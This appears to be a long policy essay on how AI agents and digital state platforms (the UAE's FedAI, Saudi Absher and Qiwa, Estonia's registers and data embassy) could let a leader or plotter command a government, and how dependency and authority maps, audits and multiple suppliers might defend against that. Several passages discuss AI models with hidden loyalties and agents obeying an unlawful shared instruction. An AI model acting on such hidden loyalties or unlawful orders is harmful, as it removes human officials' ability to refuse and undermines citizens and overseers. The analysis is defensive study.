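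This is probably the best argument for AI agents in government, but it holds only if independent auditors have access to the model, the instructions and the old cases. A leader who appoints the auditors can tell them to look at something else. If the auditors use agents from the platform they are auditing, whoever controls the platform's instructions may also control the audit. The UAE's plan carries this risk because it calls for agents to help with internal audit. The country has also put AI, data and cybersecurity under one Cabinet-level authority, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *UAE Advances Agentic AI Agenda With Federal Framework for Ministries*.

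A law could give the parliamentary opposition or a court its own right to run the address test. A leader could repeal that law, but he would have to do it openly.

### Several suppliers with the same instructions

The Forethought paper also advises governments to buy AI for critical systems from several independent developers, which would be a good defence against hidden loyalties. If two unrelated models decide the same cases and one keeps approving a certain firm's invoices while the other rejects them, somebody will probably ask why. The defence is weaker if one developer trained its model on the other model's answers, because it might have copied the other's faults.

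FedAI's 17 partners do not each supply an independent model. Arabic.AI will provide Arabic-language technology, and some of the others may mainly provide computing or software. *UAE enlists nine technology companies to accelerate government-wide adoption of Agentic AI* (Ata, 2026) lists three of the partners, Microsoft, Oracle and Google Cloud, among the companies that will help train officials to use agents, so officials may learn about agents from the same supplier whose mistakes they are supposed to spot.

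Using several AI suppliers would make little difference to the rebellious city, because every model would receive the same instruction. It might even help the leader, because if one company's agents refused to apply the instruction, he could move the work to another company's within days. A government with only one supplier would have to negotiate, although that supplier would then have a worrying amount of power over the government.

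### Who still holds the guns

An officer who wants to take power still needs soldiers for tasks such as occupying parliament, and AI agents that do office work can't replace them. Davidson and his colleagues are more worried about loyal AI in the military than in ministries. Agents that process forms also can't replace physical workers, so they could not have restored the electricity and water that strikers cut off in Berlin in 1920.

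This is a strong argument against the idea that someone could seize a state just by capturing its agents. It is much less reassuring when the usurper is already president, because the police take orders from his government. He might lack enough willing administrators to find his opponents, stop their payments and keep ordinary services running while civil servants strike. Agents could do much of that work. He could then use force against fewer people, which the police would more readily do than shoot at a crowd.

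### Losing the ability to refuse without a coup

Officials could also lose this power without anyone planning it. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that states serve their people partly because they need them. Elections are the most visible form of this dependence, but governments also need people to pay taxes, staff offices and serve in the police, and those people can refuse. If AI does more of the work, a government has less reason to care whether people cooperate.

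A government can lose the officials who might object to its orders without anyone intending it. Each ministry adopts agents because they are cheaper, faster and more consistent than staff, and because it fears falling behind other countries. Kulveit and colleagues add that agents appeal to leaders because agents they can control don't take bribes, build up their own power bases or challenge orders out of personal conviction. The first two are good reasons to automate, but a government that replaces officials for those reasons also loses the people who might object.

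The Dutch student grant officials of the early 1980s were in a similar position. They had the legal authority to reject the computer's proposal, but in practice they pressed the button to approve it. This did not lead to a coup, and most students were probably better off.

The UAE's staffing target suggests how officials could come to approve agents' decisions without checking them. Suppose an official spends 30 minutes on each case. If he has to do the work of ten people, he has three minutes per case, which is enough to read the agent's summary but not to check the file behind it. After a few years, new officials may never have decided a case themselves, so they would have little basis for disagreeing with the agent.

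Kulveit and colleagues think democracy could survive in form but lose much of its meaning as politicians come to rely on AI to recommend which laws to pass and then draft them. Their closest real-world comparison is with states that live on oil revenue, which need less tax from their citizens and tend to give them less say. The comparison is suggestive, but oil states still employ human police and clerks, so it can't establish what would happen in a state that needed neither.

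They also seem to underestimate how much voters can do while elections are still fair. A government that damages services by automating them can lose office, and its successor can hire people again. Rehiring gets harder once the experienced officials have retired. Voting also offers no protection if a leader cancels the election, because AI agents will already be doing the work and few people will be in a position to refuse.

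One partial remedy is to have officials decide a random sample of cases from scratch before they see the agent's answer. In the hardship-payment example, sampling one case in 50 would give officials 4,000 cases a month to decide. At 16 cases a day and 20 working days a month, that would take about 13 full-time officials. Some people would still know how to do the job, and a sudden rise in disagreements between officials and the agent might help them find the sentence about the rebellious city.

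## Digital government in the Gulf monarchies

Voters can't remove the ruler in any of the six Gulf monarchies (Saudi Arabia, Kuwait, Bahrain, Qatar, the United Arab Emirates and Oman), but several rulers have been removed by their brothers or sons. These countries have digitized quickly, and some of their systems control things that European systems usually don't, such as whether a person may leave the country. A ruler can use these systems against his enemies, and a relative who replaced him would gain the same power.

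### What Absher controls

Absher is the Saudi interior ministry's platform for passports, residence permits, visas and traffic fines. According to the Saudi Ministry of Human Resources and Social Development's *Guide to Services Provided for Expatriates* (2024), an employer can use it to issue a visa that lets a domestic worker leave the country and come back. The employer chooses the worker from a list and pays 200 riyals (about $53). The worker needs a valid passport and residence permit and fingerprints on file. Both the employer and the worker must have paid their traffic fines, so an employer's unpaid fine can prevent the worker from leaving the country.

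Absher also gave men control over their female relatives' travel. In May 2019 Human Rights Watch (2019) described how a woman's male guardian could use the platform to see every trip she had made and to refuse her permission to go abroad. At least three women escaped by getting their father's password and changing the permission themselves, which Absher accepted because the change came from his account.

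That August the government let women travel and apply for passports without a guardian's permission, as Human Rights Watch reported. Citizens still use Absher to issue passports for relatives under 21, according to Ajel News' *Saudi Passports Directorate outlines steps to issue passports for family members* (2026). Guardians can also stop an adult woman by reporting her "absent", which allows police to arrest her or make her go home, according to The Independent's *‘State-sanctioned domestic abuse’*, on a later Human Rights Watch report.

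### Foreign workers and the right to stay

Saudi Arabia has more than 13 million migrant workers, almost 4 million of them in private homes, according to Amnesty International's *The State of the World's Human Rights; Saudi Arabia 2025*. Under the sponsorship system, or kafala, their right to live in the country depends on an employer.

Since March 2021, most foreign workers in Saudi Arabia's private sector have been able to request their own exit visas online. The system notifies the employer, who has ten days to object, according to Arab Times' *Expats Free to Travel from Saudi Arabia Without a Sponsor's Permission* (2025). Human Rights Watch pointed out that the reform covers only people under the labour law, which excludes domestic workers.

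Saudi Arabia now enforces other rules automatically. A foreign worker whose contract ends has 60 days to find another employer, sign a new contract or leave. After that, the labour platform Qiwa automatically marks the worker "absent" and notifies the interior ministry and other authorities (Qayum, Maqbool and Mustafa, 2025, *Saudi Arabia grants expat workers 60 days*). The employer no longer has to report anything. Another rule requires foreign employees' registration to be cancelled if their work permits expire or they stay absent for more than three months after 30 June 2026 (Al Awfii and Maqbool, 2026, *Saudi Arabia clarifies Qiwa contract limits and expat cancellation rules*).

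Until July 2025, private-sector migrant workers in Kuwait only had to notify the interior ministry before most trips abroad, according to International IDEA's *Employer-controlled exit permits introduced for migrant workers* (2025). They now need their employer's approval, which they request through a government app between seven days and 24 hours before leaving, according to Gulf News' *Kuwait launches English language exit permit feature on Sahel app*. Human Rights Watch called the change "an alarming step backward" in *Kuwait’s Exit Permit Requirement Puts Migrant Workers at Risk* (2025).

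Foreign workers have no say in who rules, but these systems could weaken one of the defences that worked in Berlin in 1920. The Berliners who cut off Kapp's electricity and water were at home and could wait for him to give up. A foreign electrician in Riyadh who lost his job for striking would have 60 days to find another employer or leave. A ruler could easily force out a few organizers this way, but he couldn't force out every electrician without losing the electricity too.

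A new ruler could also use the platforms to make himself popular, for example by canceling fines or extending residence permits on his first day. In March 2026, when transport disruptions stranded visitors in Saudi Arabia, the government let hosts extend expired visas through Absher and let visitors leave without a penalty, according to Middle East Briefing's *Saudi Arabia Iqama and Visa Rules*.

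### Bans that people discover at the airport

Saudi law allows only a court, the interior minister or the state security chief to ban someone from travelling. The ban must have a fixed length, and the authorities must tell the person within a week. *Assault on Freedom of Movement*, a report by the Saudi human rights group ALQST, describes officials increasingly imposing unofficial bans that meet none of these conditions.

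People can look up their travel restrictions on Absher, but some victims of unofficial bans find out only when a border officer turns them back. The women's rights activist Loujain al-Hathloul's court-ordered travel ban ended in November 2023, but she still couldn't leave the country in 2025. She took state security to an administrative court, where the judge ruled that he had no authority to hear the case. The authorities have also banned 19 relatives of the imprisoned cleric Salman al-Odah from traveling.

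This is good evidence that the systems protect a ruler from critics. A ruler can impose a travel ban without jailing anyone, and the ban can silence a critic abroad who worries about relatives at home. However, activists don't command troops, and they did not displace the ruler in any of the three best-known Gulf cases.

### Three rulers displaced by relatives

In August 1966 the ruling family of Abu Dhabi replaced Sheikh Shakhbut, who had been reluctant to spend the emirate's new oil money, with his brother Zayed. Britain, which still handled Abu Dhabi's defence and foreign relations, backed the change, and a British-officered force made sure Shakhbut left. A digital payment system could have helped Zayed afterwards, by letting him put oil money into every household's account within days, but it would not have won him the support of his family or the British.

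Sultan Said bin Taimur of Oman kept his son Qaboos, his most dangerous rival, in the town of Salalah for years, under watch and with few visitors. In July 1970 Qaboos overthrew him there with the help of British officers who served in the sultan's own forces. A digital exit ban would have confined Qaboos with less effort, but it wouldn't have stopped the coup, because he didn't need to leave Salalah to carry it out. Reading his messages might have exposed the plot, but only if the people reading them were loyal to the sultan.

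Qatar's emir, Sheikh Khalifa, was in Switzerland in June 1995 when his son Hamad, the crown prince and defence minister, took power with the support of the armed forces and much of the ruling family. Khalifa still controlled a great deal of money abroad, which the new government pursued through foreign courts, and his supporters attempted a counter-coup in February 1996. With today's systems, Hamad could have cancelled Khalifa's digital identity, frozen his accounts at Qatari banks and stopped his supporters at the airport on the first day, but he would still have needed a foreign court to freeze money in a foreign bank.

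In each case, the successor needed relatives and armed men to take power. Digital systems would have helped him most in the following weeks, and might have spared Hamad a counter-coup. In Abu Dhabi and Oman, British support mattered more than any database could have.

### The Saudi detentions of 2017

In June 2017 King Salman replaced his nephew Mohammed bin Nayef as crown prince with his own son, Mohammed bin Salman. Bin Nayef had also headed the interior ministry, which runs Absher. US officials told the New York Times that the authorities then confined him to his home and banned him from going abroad (cited in Human Rights Watch, *Saudi Arabia*, 2017). An insider told Reuters that nobody at the ministry had resisted his removal. Running the systems evidently did not protect him once the king had turned against him.

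The new crown prince moved against other members of the elite that November. Miles (2018) writes that the authorities closed the private-jet area of Riyadh airport at midnight the night before the king announced an anti-corruption committee under the crown prince. Arab News' *Cabinet reshuffle, crackdown on corruption in Saudi Arabia* reports that the committee could order arrests and travel bans, freeze accounts and block transfers. Human Rights Watch noted that the committee apparently didn't need a judge's approval.

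Security forces detained dozens of princes, ministers and businessmen, holding many of them in Riyadh's Ritz-Carlton hotel. The most important detainee for the succession was Prince Miteb, who commanded the National Guard, a powerful armed force. The crown prince invited him to a meeting, and he "never came back", according to an insider quoted in *A house divided*, the Cyprus Mail's reprint of a Reuters report.

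Banks froze the detainees' accounts two days after the arrests. By the next day they had frozen more than 1,200 accounts, including some that belonged to companies, according to The Jerusalem Post. The central bank then explained, in SAMA's *Upon the request of the Attorney General, the Saudi Arabian Monetary Authority* (2017), that it had told banks to release the companies' accounts after cancelling the accused owners' authority over them. The government had taken control of the accounts from the owners, but the companies could still use them to pay staff and suppliers.

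The government said that its investigators had spent three years gathering evidence of corruption and that at least $100 billion was missing. Another of Reuters' sources said the campaign was aimed at the family and "the rest is window dressing". Both accounts could be true, since a prince can be both corrupt and a rival.

The crown prince already had the king's backing and the security forces when he used these controls. A closed airport terminal kept people from flying out, and Miteb, the only man with his own army, came in response to an ordinary invitation. None of these accounts mentions Absher. Someone who controlled only the banks' computers could have frozen Miteb's money, but he would still have had the National Guard.

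### Whether digital repression keeps regimes in power

In *Digital Repression in Autocracies* (2020), Frantz, Kendall-Taylor and Wright tested whether autocracies that use more digital repression last longer. They combined experts' ratings of six practices, including internet filtering, shutdowns and social media monitoring, into one score for each regime in each year. They then compared the scores with 41 regime collapses between 2001 and 2017.

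The average regime had a 3.7% chance of collapsing in a given year. A score one point higher, slightly more than a standard deviation, was associated with an annual chance about 1.3 percentage points lower. At those rates, a regime's chance of surviving ten years would be about 78% (0.976¹⁰) instead of 69% (0.963¹⁰).

This result was no longer statistically significant under two other standard methods. The effect of changes within each regime over time was close to zero, so regimes that increased their digital repression did not become measurably safer. Long-lived regimes may simply be richer or better organized in ways that the data don't capture. Tunisia's regime had the third-highest average score in the study, and protesters brought it down in 2011.

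The evidence on protest is stronger. A one-point rise in a regime's score lowered the chance of a protest that year by 4 to 6%, from a baseline of 58%. Frantz and her colleagues also found that torture and political killings rose with digital repression, which suggests that rulers use the new tools to target violence more precisely rather than to replace it. They think protest has become the main danger to dictatorships. Coups ended about a third of the regimes that fell between 1946 and 2000, but only about 9% of those that fell from 2001 to 2017.

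For the Gulf, the study's most serious limit is that it tracks changes of regime rather than changes of ruler. It lists Oman as a single regime since 1741, so Qaboos's overthrow of his father would not count as a change. Qatar and Bahrain don't appear in its list of scores. The score also leaves out exit bans, residence systems and frozen accounts. Saudi Arabia had the fourth-highest average score and Kuwait was just below the middle, yet the same families still rule both.

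Repeating the test with newer data might help. *Digital Repression Index (updated 2024 data)* (Feldstein, 2025) covers 2005 to 2024, which would add seven years. But technology may not determine how a government behaves. Daminov compared 83 non-democratic regimes and notes that some technologically advanced autocracies seldom use covert repression, while some less advanced ones use much more of it.

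### Protection for the ruler or a prize for his successor

Digital administration probably protects Gulf rulers from activists, protesters and striking foreign workers. It also lets them watch people with software, which takes far fewer officers, so fewer can betray them. By comparison, Frantz and her colleagues cite an estimate that East Germany had one spy for every 66 citizens.

A relative who wants the throne also has fewer officers to win over. Saudi kings used to share power with senior princes, none of whom could impose his will on the others. A prince who ran a ministry could bargain with a new king, because the king needed the ministry's staff. That prince has less to offer if the king can use a shared platform to issue permits, freeze accounts and make payments. In the Emirates, FedAI could have the same effect on federal ministries, though each of the seven emirates would still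 have its own ruling family.

Control of a Gulf monarchy's digital systems would be of little use to outsiders. Foreign attackers can damage the systems, as strikes on Gulf data centres have shown, but the ruling family and the guard would not accept their claim to rule. Even for the ruler's relatives, control of the systems may be more a result of taking power than a means of taking it. No Gulf monarch has lost his throne in a palace coup since 1995, although Kuwait's parliament removed an ailing emir in 2006 and a relative succeeded him. Digital control can't explain why palace coups first stopped, because these platforms came much later.

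If digital systems mainly protect rulers, they should expose more palace plots before anyone acts. If they mainly help successors, plots should succeed about as often as before, but the winner should give fewer posts and less money to his relatives and face fewer counter-coups. Researchers could compare these concessions with those that Zayed, Qaboos and Hamad made. They would need data on individual rulers, including failed plots, and would probably have to look beyond the six Gulf monarchies to find enough cases. They couldn't rely only on the plots that governments announce, because rulers may invent plots to justify arresting relatives.

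## Finding the systems on which everything else depends

Mohammed bin Nayef ran Absher, but the Saudi king was still able to dismiss him. A government that wants to know how someone could paralyse it or take it over therefore has to find out which components its work depends on and who can give orders to the people running them. Governments have put much more effort into finding the components.

### From a pension to a fuel lorry

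To make a dependency map, officials first list the functions that the state can't do without, such as paying pensions, answering emergency calls and collecting tax. They write down what each function needs, including registers, a login service, networks, electricity, suppliers and people with particular skills. Then they write down what each of those things needs, and mark everything that more than one function depends on.

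Even a single online service has a long list of dependencies. RIA's *How to make public services more resilient* traces one from the developer who writes the code to the server that runs it, the data centre that provides the server with power, cooling and a guarded building, and the user's own internet connection. Many public services also depend on RIA's central services, such as the shared parts of X-Road.

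Some dependencies appear only several steps down. Laud, Bahşi and colleagues (2020), in *Elutähtsate teenuste ristsõltuvuste analüüs*, a study of how Estonia's vital services depend on one another, give the example of a system that runs on grid electricity and has a generator as a backup. In simplified form, their rule for whether it works is:

*T = e or (v > 0)*

Here *T* means that the system is working, *e* means that the grid is supplying power, and *v* is the fuel left in the generator's tank, which has to be refilled by road. Blocked roads do no harm while the grid is working, but if the grid fails too, the system stops when the tank is empty. With a 24-hour tank, the system would keep working if it lost both the grid and the roads for an afternoon, but not for two days.

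The grid and the roads together form a cut set, a group of components whose joint loss stops a function. A cut set is minimal if it stops being a cut set when any member is left out (Vatn, 2011, *Finding minimal cut sets in combined event- and fault tree systems*). A single point of failure is a cut set with one member. If the filling station's pumps also ran on grid electricity and had no backup, a long power cut would stop the system even with the roads open, making the grid a single point of failure.

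The US nuclear industry took up this kind of risk analysis after the Three Mile Island accident in 1979. NASA had earlier calculated a mission's chance of success and found it unacceptably low. According to NASA's *Fault Tree Handbook with Aerospace Applications* (2002), that result discouraged the agency from making such calculations until after it lost the space shuttle Challenger in 1986. A government might likewise abandon the map of its own systems if it showed an unacceptably high risk.

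### Numbers for an invented country

Suppose a country has ten essential functions, one of which is paying pensions. Paying them requires the pension system, the population register, the login service and the state network. Each works 99.9% of the time, so each is down for nearly nine hours a year. If they fail independently, all four are working 0.999⁴ of the time, or about 99.6%, so pension payments are down for about 35 hours a year.

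If each component had a spare, and the spares also failed independently, the chance that a component and its spare were both down at a given moment would be 0.001², or one in a million, and payments would be down for only about two minutes a year. But if the spares were in the same building as the originals, and the building lost power for five hours a year, payments would be down for at least five hours. In 2025, hardly any of South Korea's systems had even a standby server.

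The same arithmetic can apply to misuse of the payment system. Suppose three officials have to approve a payment, and plotters who want to pay a militia have a 10% chance of bribing, frightening or deceiving each official. If the chances are independent, the plotters succeed with probability 0.1³, or 0.001.

Now suppose all three officials approve payments through one identity service, which the plotters have a 2% chance of taking over. If they do, they can approve the payment in all three names. Their chance of success rises to 0.02 + 0.98 × 0.001, or about 0.021, which is about 21 times as high as before.

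Nearly all of this risk comes from the identity service, so adding more officials barely helps. A fourth approver would lower the plotters' chance only from 2.1% to 2.0%. Having one of the original three confirm each payment in some other way, such as in person at the bank, would lower their chance to about 0.3% (0.02 × 0.1 + 0.98 × 0.001), because they would still need that official even if they controlled the identity service.

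These figures only illustrate the method. Unlike a server's failure rate, the chance that a particular official will give in to a threat can't be measured. That chance would also rise for all three officials at once if they came to believe the plotters were winning.

Requiring extra approvals makes payments harder to command but also easier to stop, because any of the three officials can hold up a lawful pension payment by refusing to approve it or by being ill.

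### What Estonia has found

Estonian law lists vital services, including electricity, data transmission, payments, and digital identification and signing. The Riigikogu's *Emergency Act* (2017), as in force in the first half of 2026, requires providers of these services to assess the risks of an interruption and plan how to restore service. They must also hold an exercise at least every two years and reduce their dependence on other vital services, for example by duplicating equipment, contracts and staff. More than 400 companies now have these duties, according to the Estonian Chamber of Commerce and Industry's *Amendments to the Emergency Act Expand the Scope of Essential Service Providers*.

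Providers used to have incomplete knowledge of their own dependencies. *Elutähtsate teenuste osutamist mõjutavate tegurite kaardistamise uuring* (2016), which KPMG carried out for RIA, covered 24 providers in 12 sectors. All 24 depended on electricity and communications, but 70% had not assessed their dependence on every sector in the study. Only a third had updated their risk analyses and plans since the start of 2015.

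Laud and his co-authors later tried to combine several providers' risk analyses into one model. They had documents from the city of Tallinn, a large hospital, the electricity grid operator and the certification company SK ID Solutions. Each document recorded what would happen if the provider lost one thing it needed, but not if it lost several at once. The modellers couldn't find cut sets with more than one member from such documents, so they had to judge for themselves how the losses would combine. They also learned in interviews that several providers would compete for the same skilled workers in a crisis.

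In January 2026 Estonia's national audit office, Riigikontroll, reported on what would happen to four important services if the country's data links failed. *Riigi teenuste toimimine andmeside katkemise korral* (2026) concludes that emergency help, public warnings, payments between banks and payments from the treasury would generally continue, but with serious disruption.

Most of Estonia's public warning channels share a hidden dependency on data links. The country can warn people by radio, television, text message, website, crisis phone line and siren, but in a complete data outage only radio would work without delays or faults. Officials could not send the text messages or set off the sirens centrally, and the Rescue Board had never tried its other way of starting the sirens. A usurper who cut the data links would therefore leave the government with one reliable way to tell everybody that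 the coup was failing, and control of radio might matter as much as it did in the coups Singh studied.

The auditors also found that the ministry and the telecom companies had planned for power cuts but not for their dependence on other vital services, such as fuel supply. The minister saw no need to amend the national emergency plan for now, but the ministry said it would take the auditors' advice into account when it approved the companies' new plans in 2026.

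### What Britain and Singapore have found

The British government began collecting detailed, reliable data on its departments' cyber security only in April 2023. Before that, departments assessed themselves. According to the National Audit Office's *Government cyber resilience* (2025), 35 departments then named 72 IT systems critical to their most important services, and independent reviewers examined 58 of them. They found weaknesses in several basic controls, including asset management, the tracking of equipment and software that a department needs in order to trace all its systems' dependencies.

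The exercise also left out the government's oldest systems, because many of its recommended security controls would not apply to them. Departments reported at least 228 of these "legacy" systems in March 2024. They gave 63 of them the highest risk rating and had no fully funded plan to fix 120. The auditors concluded that the government did not know how vulnerable these systems were to attack.

Such a map can also leave out suppliers. In June 2024 a cyberattack on a company that ran laboratory tests for hospitals in south-east London made two hospital trusts postpone 10,152 outpatient appointments and 1,710 planned procedures.

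In January 2026 the UK government told departments, in its *Government Cyber Action Plan*, to invest urgently in replacing legacy systems. The plan also creates a central cyber unit with more than £210 million, according to the law firm Bird & Bird's *UK Government Cyber Action Plan*. Departments will no longer oversee the riskiest shared suppliers separately. This should help the government notice when many departments depend on the same company, which no department can see from its own list of suppliers. The plan's first phase runs until April 2027, so it is too early to judge the results.

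Singapore regulates computer systems that it has designated as critical information infrastructure. In July 2025 it disclosed that UNC3886, which The Record describes as a China-linked espionage group, was attacking this infrastructure. In February 2026 the country's Cyber Security Agency said in *Largest multi-agency cyber operation mounted to counter threat* that the group had targeted all four major telecom operators.

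The operation to remove the intruders was Singapore's largest coordinated response to a cyberattack. The CSA says that phone and internet services were not disrupted and that there was no evidence that customers' data had been compromised. But the case raises doubts about the common practice of treating lines from different telecom companies as independent backups. A hospital with lines from any two of the four operators would have relied on networks that the same group had entered. Nothing published shows that the group could have shut down all four at once.

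Singapore has since widened its requirements. By the end of 2027, owners of critical infrastructure must obtain a security certificate that covers both the designated systems and the rest of their organization. Without such a requirement, an official list of critical systems can encourage owners to neglect the ordinary office computers connected to those systems.

### Mapping who can give orders

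All of these exercises are mainly about what would happen if something stopped working or an intruder got in. Estonia's Emergency Act defines a vital service by the harm that its interruption would cause, and its list names neither X-Road nor any register. That definition is reasonable for a law about emergencies, but it doesn't cover a false entry in the population register, which wouldn't interrupt anything. The British government's definition of cyber resilience is about keeping services running and data safe during "adverse cyber security events", which would not normally include an unlawful order from a minister.

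A map of authority would record who can make each system act, and who can stop them. For every important system, it would need to list the people or offices that can:

- approve an action alone
- change access rights, or the number of approvals an action needs
- edit the software, or the instructions that AI agents share
- switch off the logs or suspend the people who review them
- appoint, dismiss or overrule anyone else on the list

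In the invented country, the two maps would rank the same components very differently.

| Component | Functions that stop if it fails for a week (out of ten) | What somebody who controlled it could do |
|---|---|---|
| State network | 10 | Cut offices off, but not sign a valid order |
| Login service | 8 | Approve payments in any official's name |
| Population register | 6 | Delete people or change what they are entitled to |
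| List of staff permissions | 0 | Make an ally an approver in any system |
| Team that reviews the logs | 0 | Let misuse go unreported |
| Office that appoints senior managers | 0 | Replace a manager who refuses an order |

An engineer could reasonably leave the last three rows off a dependency map. If nobody could edit the list of permissions for a week, for example, staff would keep the permissions they had. But an insider who wanted to command the state would find these three components more useful than the network. Two of them were at issue in the US Treasury case, which involved a mistaken change to access rights and the choice of a new overseer.

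Estonia already has a partial map of who has authority over key systems. Providers of vital services must identify the important tasks that involve running these systems, giving people access to them or planning for interruptions. They must then check the identity and criminal record of anyone who does these tasks, before the person starts and every two years afterwards. This should produce a useful list of people with technical power. However, a clean criminal record is weak evidence that someone would refuse an unlawful order, and the checks don't cover the ministers who might give one.

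The map would also have to include ministers' powers, some of which apply only in a crisis. Under the Emergency Act, the authority handling an emergency can order other public bodies to take or stop a measure. They have to obey at once unless the authority sets another deadline, and the usual law on administrative procedure doesn't apply to the order. If the government declares an "emergency situation", it puts one minister in charge, and that minister can make telecom companies restrict their services. Officials can also be sent to work at another agency without their consent.

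Most of these powers would be sensible in a flood, and the law limits them. Orders have to respect each body's legal powers, and soldiers can't take over traffic control or keep order in the emergency zone without the president's approval. But the government can declare an emergency situation after a catastrophe, and the law counts a prolonged failure of a vital service as a catastrophe. A leader who secretly caused such a failure, or let one continue, could therefore use it to obtain greater powers. Seeing this risk requires both the dependency map, which shows how to cause the failure, and the map of authority, which shows who would gain from it.

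These rules may change. A December 2025 note from the law firm RASK, *The new crisis management framework imposes costly additional obligations*, describes a planned Estonian framework that would combine civil emergency and defence duties.

A government could test its map of authority by running exercises on a copy of the real system. For example, a test team could send the pension agency an order to stop paying everyone in one city, then record who questioned the order and who could have blocked it. A sitting leader has little reason to commission such a test, so an audit office that reports to parliament, as Estonia's does, would be a better choice.

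### Keeping the map from attackers

Laud and his colleagues warn that a model combining all the vital services would let an attacker learn about the services' weak points in one place. The intruders in Singapore seem to have wanted such information. According to Computer Weekly, they took a small amount of technical data, which the authorities believe was about the operators' networks and would help with further attacks.

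KPMG's consultants found that Estonian providers varied widely in how well they protected their risk analyses, and worried that some might email their plans to the authorities unencrypted. They still recommended a central table of dependencies that included subcontractors. They advised keeping shared documents in an environment separated from outside networks, and studying the benefits and security risks before building it.

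Another way to protect the map is to divide it up. Laud and his colleagues proposed that each provider describe its own part and see other providers' parts only where it uses their services. Only the simulation would need the whole model, and they planned to study ways to run it without revealing the data to anyone.

Governments also limit what they publish. Riigikontroll restricted access to its full 2026 report for five years and released a summary. Singapore waited almost seven months to say which companies UNC3886 had attacked. The British auditors published the number of legacy systems but did not name them in their summary. Limited disclosure gives parliament and the public some idea of how exposed the state is without telling attackers where to start.

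This kind of secrecy doesn't stop a leader who exceeds his powers, because his own government holds the map. In Estonia, the Government Office, which supports the prime minister and cabinet, can request any vital service provider's risk analysis and plan. The office needs these documents to prepare for disasters, but a usurper who controlled it could request them too.

A government could safely publish much of a map of authority. Laws already set out which minister can overrule which agency, so plotters would learn little from seeing those rules in one place, but a judge or journalist might notice that one person could approve payments, change access rights and dismiss the auditors. The names of administrators with access need more protection, since plotters could use them to decide whom to bribe or arrest.

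## Copies of the state's data kept abroad

A dependency map may show that one fire or invading army could destroy both a register and its backup. Estonia keeps copies of important registers in Luxembourg, about 1,600 kilometres from Tallinn, to protect against disasters, cyberattacks and war. The copies could also be useful after a coup, depending on what kind they are and who can access them.

### Backups, live copies and running sites

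A backup is a copy that staff make at intervals, so a disaster wipes out every change made since the last backup. A live copy receives each change as it happens, so at most a few seconds of changes are lost. Paying a pension from either kind of copy also requires the register's programs, a working login service and people who know how to run them. A site that has all of these allows failover, which means switching a service to a spare copy when the main one fails.

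Suppose a land register records 1,000 changes a day and its data centre burns down. The recovery times below are rough because they depend on how well staff have prepared.

| Copy abroad | Changes lost | Time until the register works again |
|---|---|---|
| Backup every three months | Up to about 90,000 | Weeks, if staff must first find servers and install programs |
| Backup every night | Up to 1,000 | The same |
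| Live copy | A handful at most | Days, because the data are ready but the programs are not |
| Site that can run the register | A handful at most | Minutes or hours, if staff have practised |

To avoid losing any data, the main system has to wait for the copy to confirm each change. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200,000 kilometres a second, so a round trip between Tallinn and Luxembourg takes at least 16 milliseconds. That delay is short enough for a land register. A broken connection is a bigger problem, because the main system then has to stop accepting changes or accept changes that the copy doesn't receive.

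If the sites in Tallinn and Luxembourg both keep accepting changes, an owner could sell the same flat to a different buyer through each, and both buyers would have a genuine entry in the land register. The OECD's 2017 case study *Establishing the first Data Embassy in the world* lists this among the problems Estonia still had to solve. Estonia needed a way to prove that there was one set of entries, in one order. It couldn't rely on paper records, because its land register counts as evidence only in digital form.

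Engineers often deal with this by running three sites and accepting a change only once two of them have recorded it. If one site loses its connection to the other two, it stops accepting changes and the other two continue. This keeps the register consistent, but a usurper who held two of the sites would automatically have the official version.

### Estonia's data embassy

Before Estonia had servers abroad, it sent backups of five of its ten most important registers to its embassies every three months. In 2018, Riigikontroll, the national audit office, found that nobody had tested whether a working system could be rebuilt from these copies. The registers' owners told the auditors that it would probably be impossible to get a system running quickly from them, according to ERR News' *National audit office identifies weaknesses in critical database care*. For the other five registers, nothing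 guaranteed that the data would survive the loss of the data centres in Estonia.

A data embassy is a server site in another country that stays under the sending state's control and has legal immunity. In June 2017, the prime ministers of Estonia and Luxembourg signed an agreement for an Estonian data embassy in Luxembourg. The agreement's text is in the bill by which Luxembourg's parliament approved it, *Projet de loi portant approbation du „Agreement between the Grand Duchy* (Chambre des Députés, 2017).

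Luxembourg provides and guards the room, and Estonia pays rent and owns the equipment. Luxembourg's police, judges and soldiers may not enter without permission from Estonia's "authorised representative", although the agreement presumes permission in a fire or similar emergency. No court can seize the equipment. The data count as Estonia's archives, which Luxembourg may not search. Luxembourg also may not censor or restrict the site's communications.

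Despite the name, the site isn't an embassy. According to a memorandum attached to the bill, it isn't covered by the Vienna Convention on Diplomatic Relations, the treaty that protects embassies. The agreement includes many of the same protections but gives people no immunity, so an Estonian engineer who works there has no special status.

e-Estonia, the state's promotional website, lists the ten registers chosen for copying. They cover the population, land ownership, land boundaries, businesses, taxpayers, pensions and identity documents, along with the court files, the treasury's system and the official publication of laws. Estonia had moved the first four by June 2019 and planned to move the rest by September, Euronews (2019) reported. Some registers may have live copies and others periodic backups.

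Estonian officials planned to keep the servers' location secret, according to ERR News' *Estonian government approves setting up data embassy in Luxembourg*. Luxembourg's promotional website now names the company whose data centre houses them.

### Thirteen systems out of 122

e-Estonia also describes the site as capable of operating the most critical services. That may be true of the servers, but few of the state's systems are ready to run on them or anywhere else abroad. The government had promised that all critical databases and systems would be able to operate outside Estonia by the first quarter of 2027. By June 2026 only 13 of the 122 on its list could, or about 11%, according to Riigikontroll's *Märgukiri auditi „Riigiasutuste infotehnoloogia majutusteenused“ tulemuste kohta* (2026), a letter to the minister for justice and digital affairs. The auditors concluded that the government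 would miss its deadline.

They gave several reasons. Programmers still have to adapt 18 to 20 of the systems before they can run in a cloud, and the state is short of people with the necessary skills. In three of the ten ministries' areas the auditors examined, officials didn't know how much money they would need, and in two they hadn't finished deciding which systems to move. Ministries also had no common method for deciding what counted as critical, so the figure of 122 may be wrong.

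The state has set no standard for testing these systems either. Their owners had not specified how quickly each system should start abroad, or how staff should back it up, restore it and test it. Without such requirements, even the 13 systems that can run abroad might not start in time to be useful. *Estonia's Digital Safety Net Slips* (Teige, 2026) reports that the auditor general presented the same figures to parliament in November.

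The crisis website kriis.ee, a small service, is further along. Since 2025, the Government Office has been able to manage it from clouds in Estonia and abroad, according to the Estonian National Audit Office's *Functioning of critical services in the event of a data outage*. People still need a working data connection to open the site.

Cerulus and O'Regan (2026) report in *L'Estonia ha un piano digitale per difendersi dalla Russia* that Estonia is now moving systems to other sites in Europe as well as to Luxembourg. Estonia's engineers are building applications for Microsoft's and Amazon's clouds and the state's own. Tõnu Grünberg, one of the plan's designers, wants every essential service to stay online even under military occupation.

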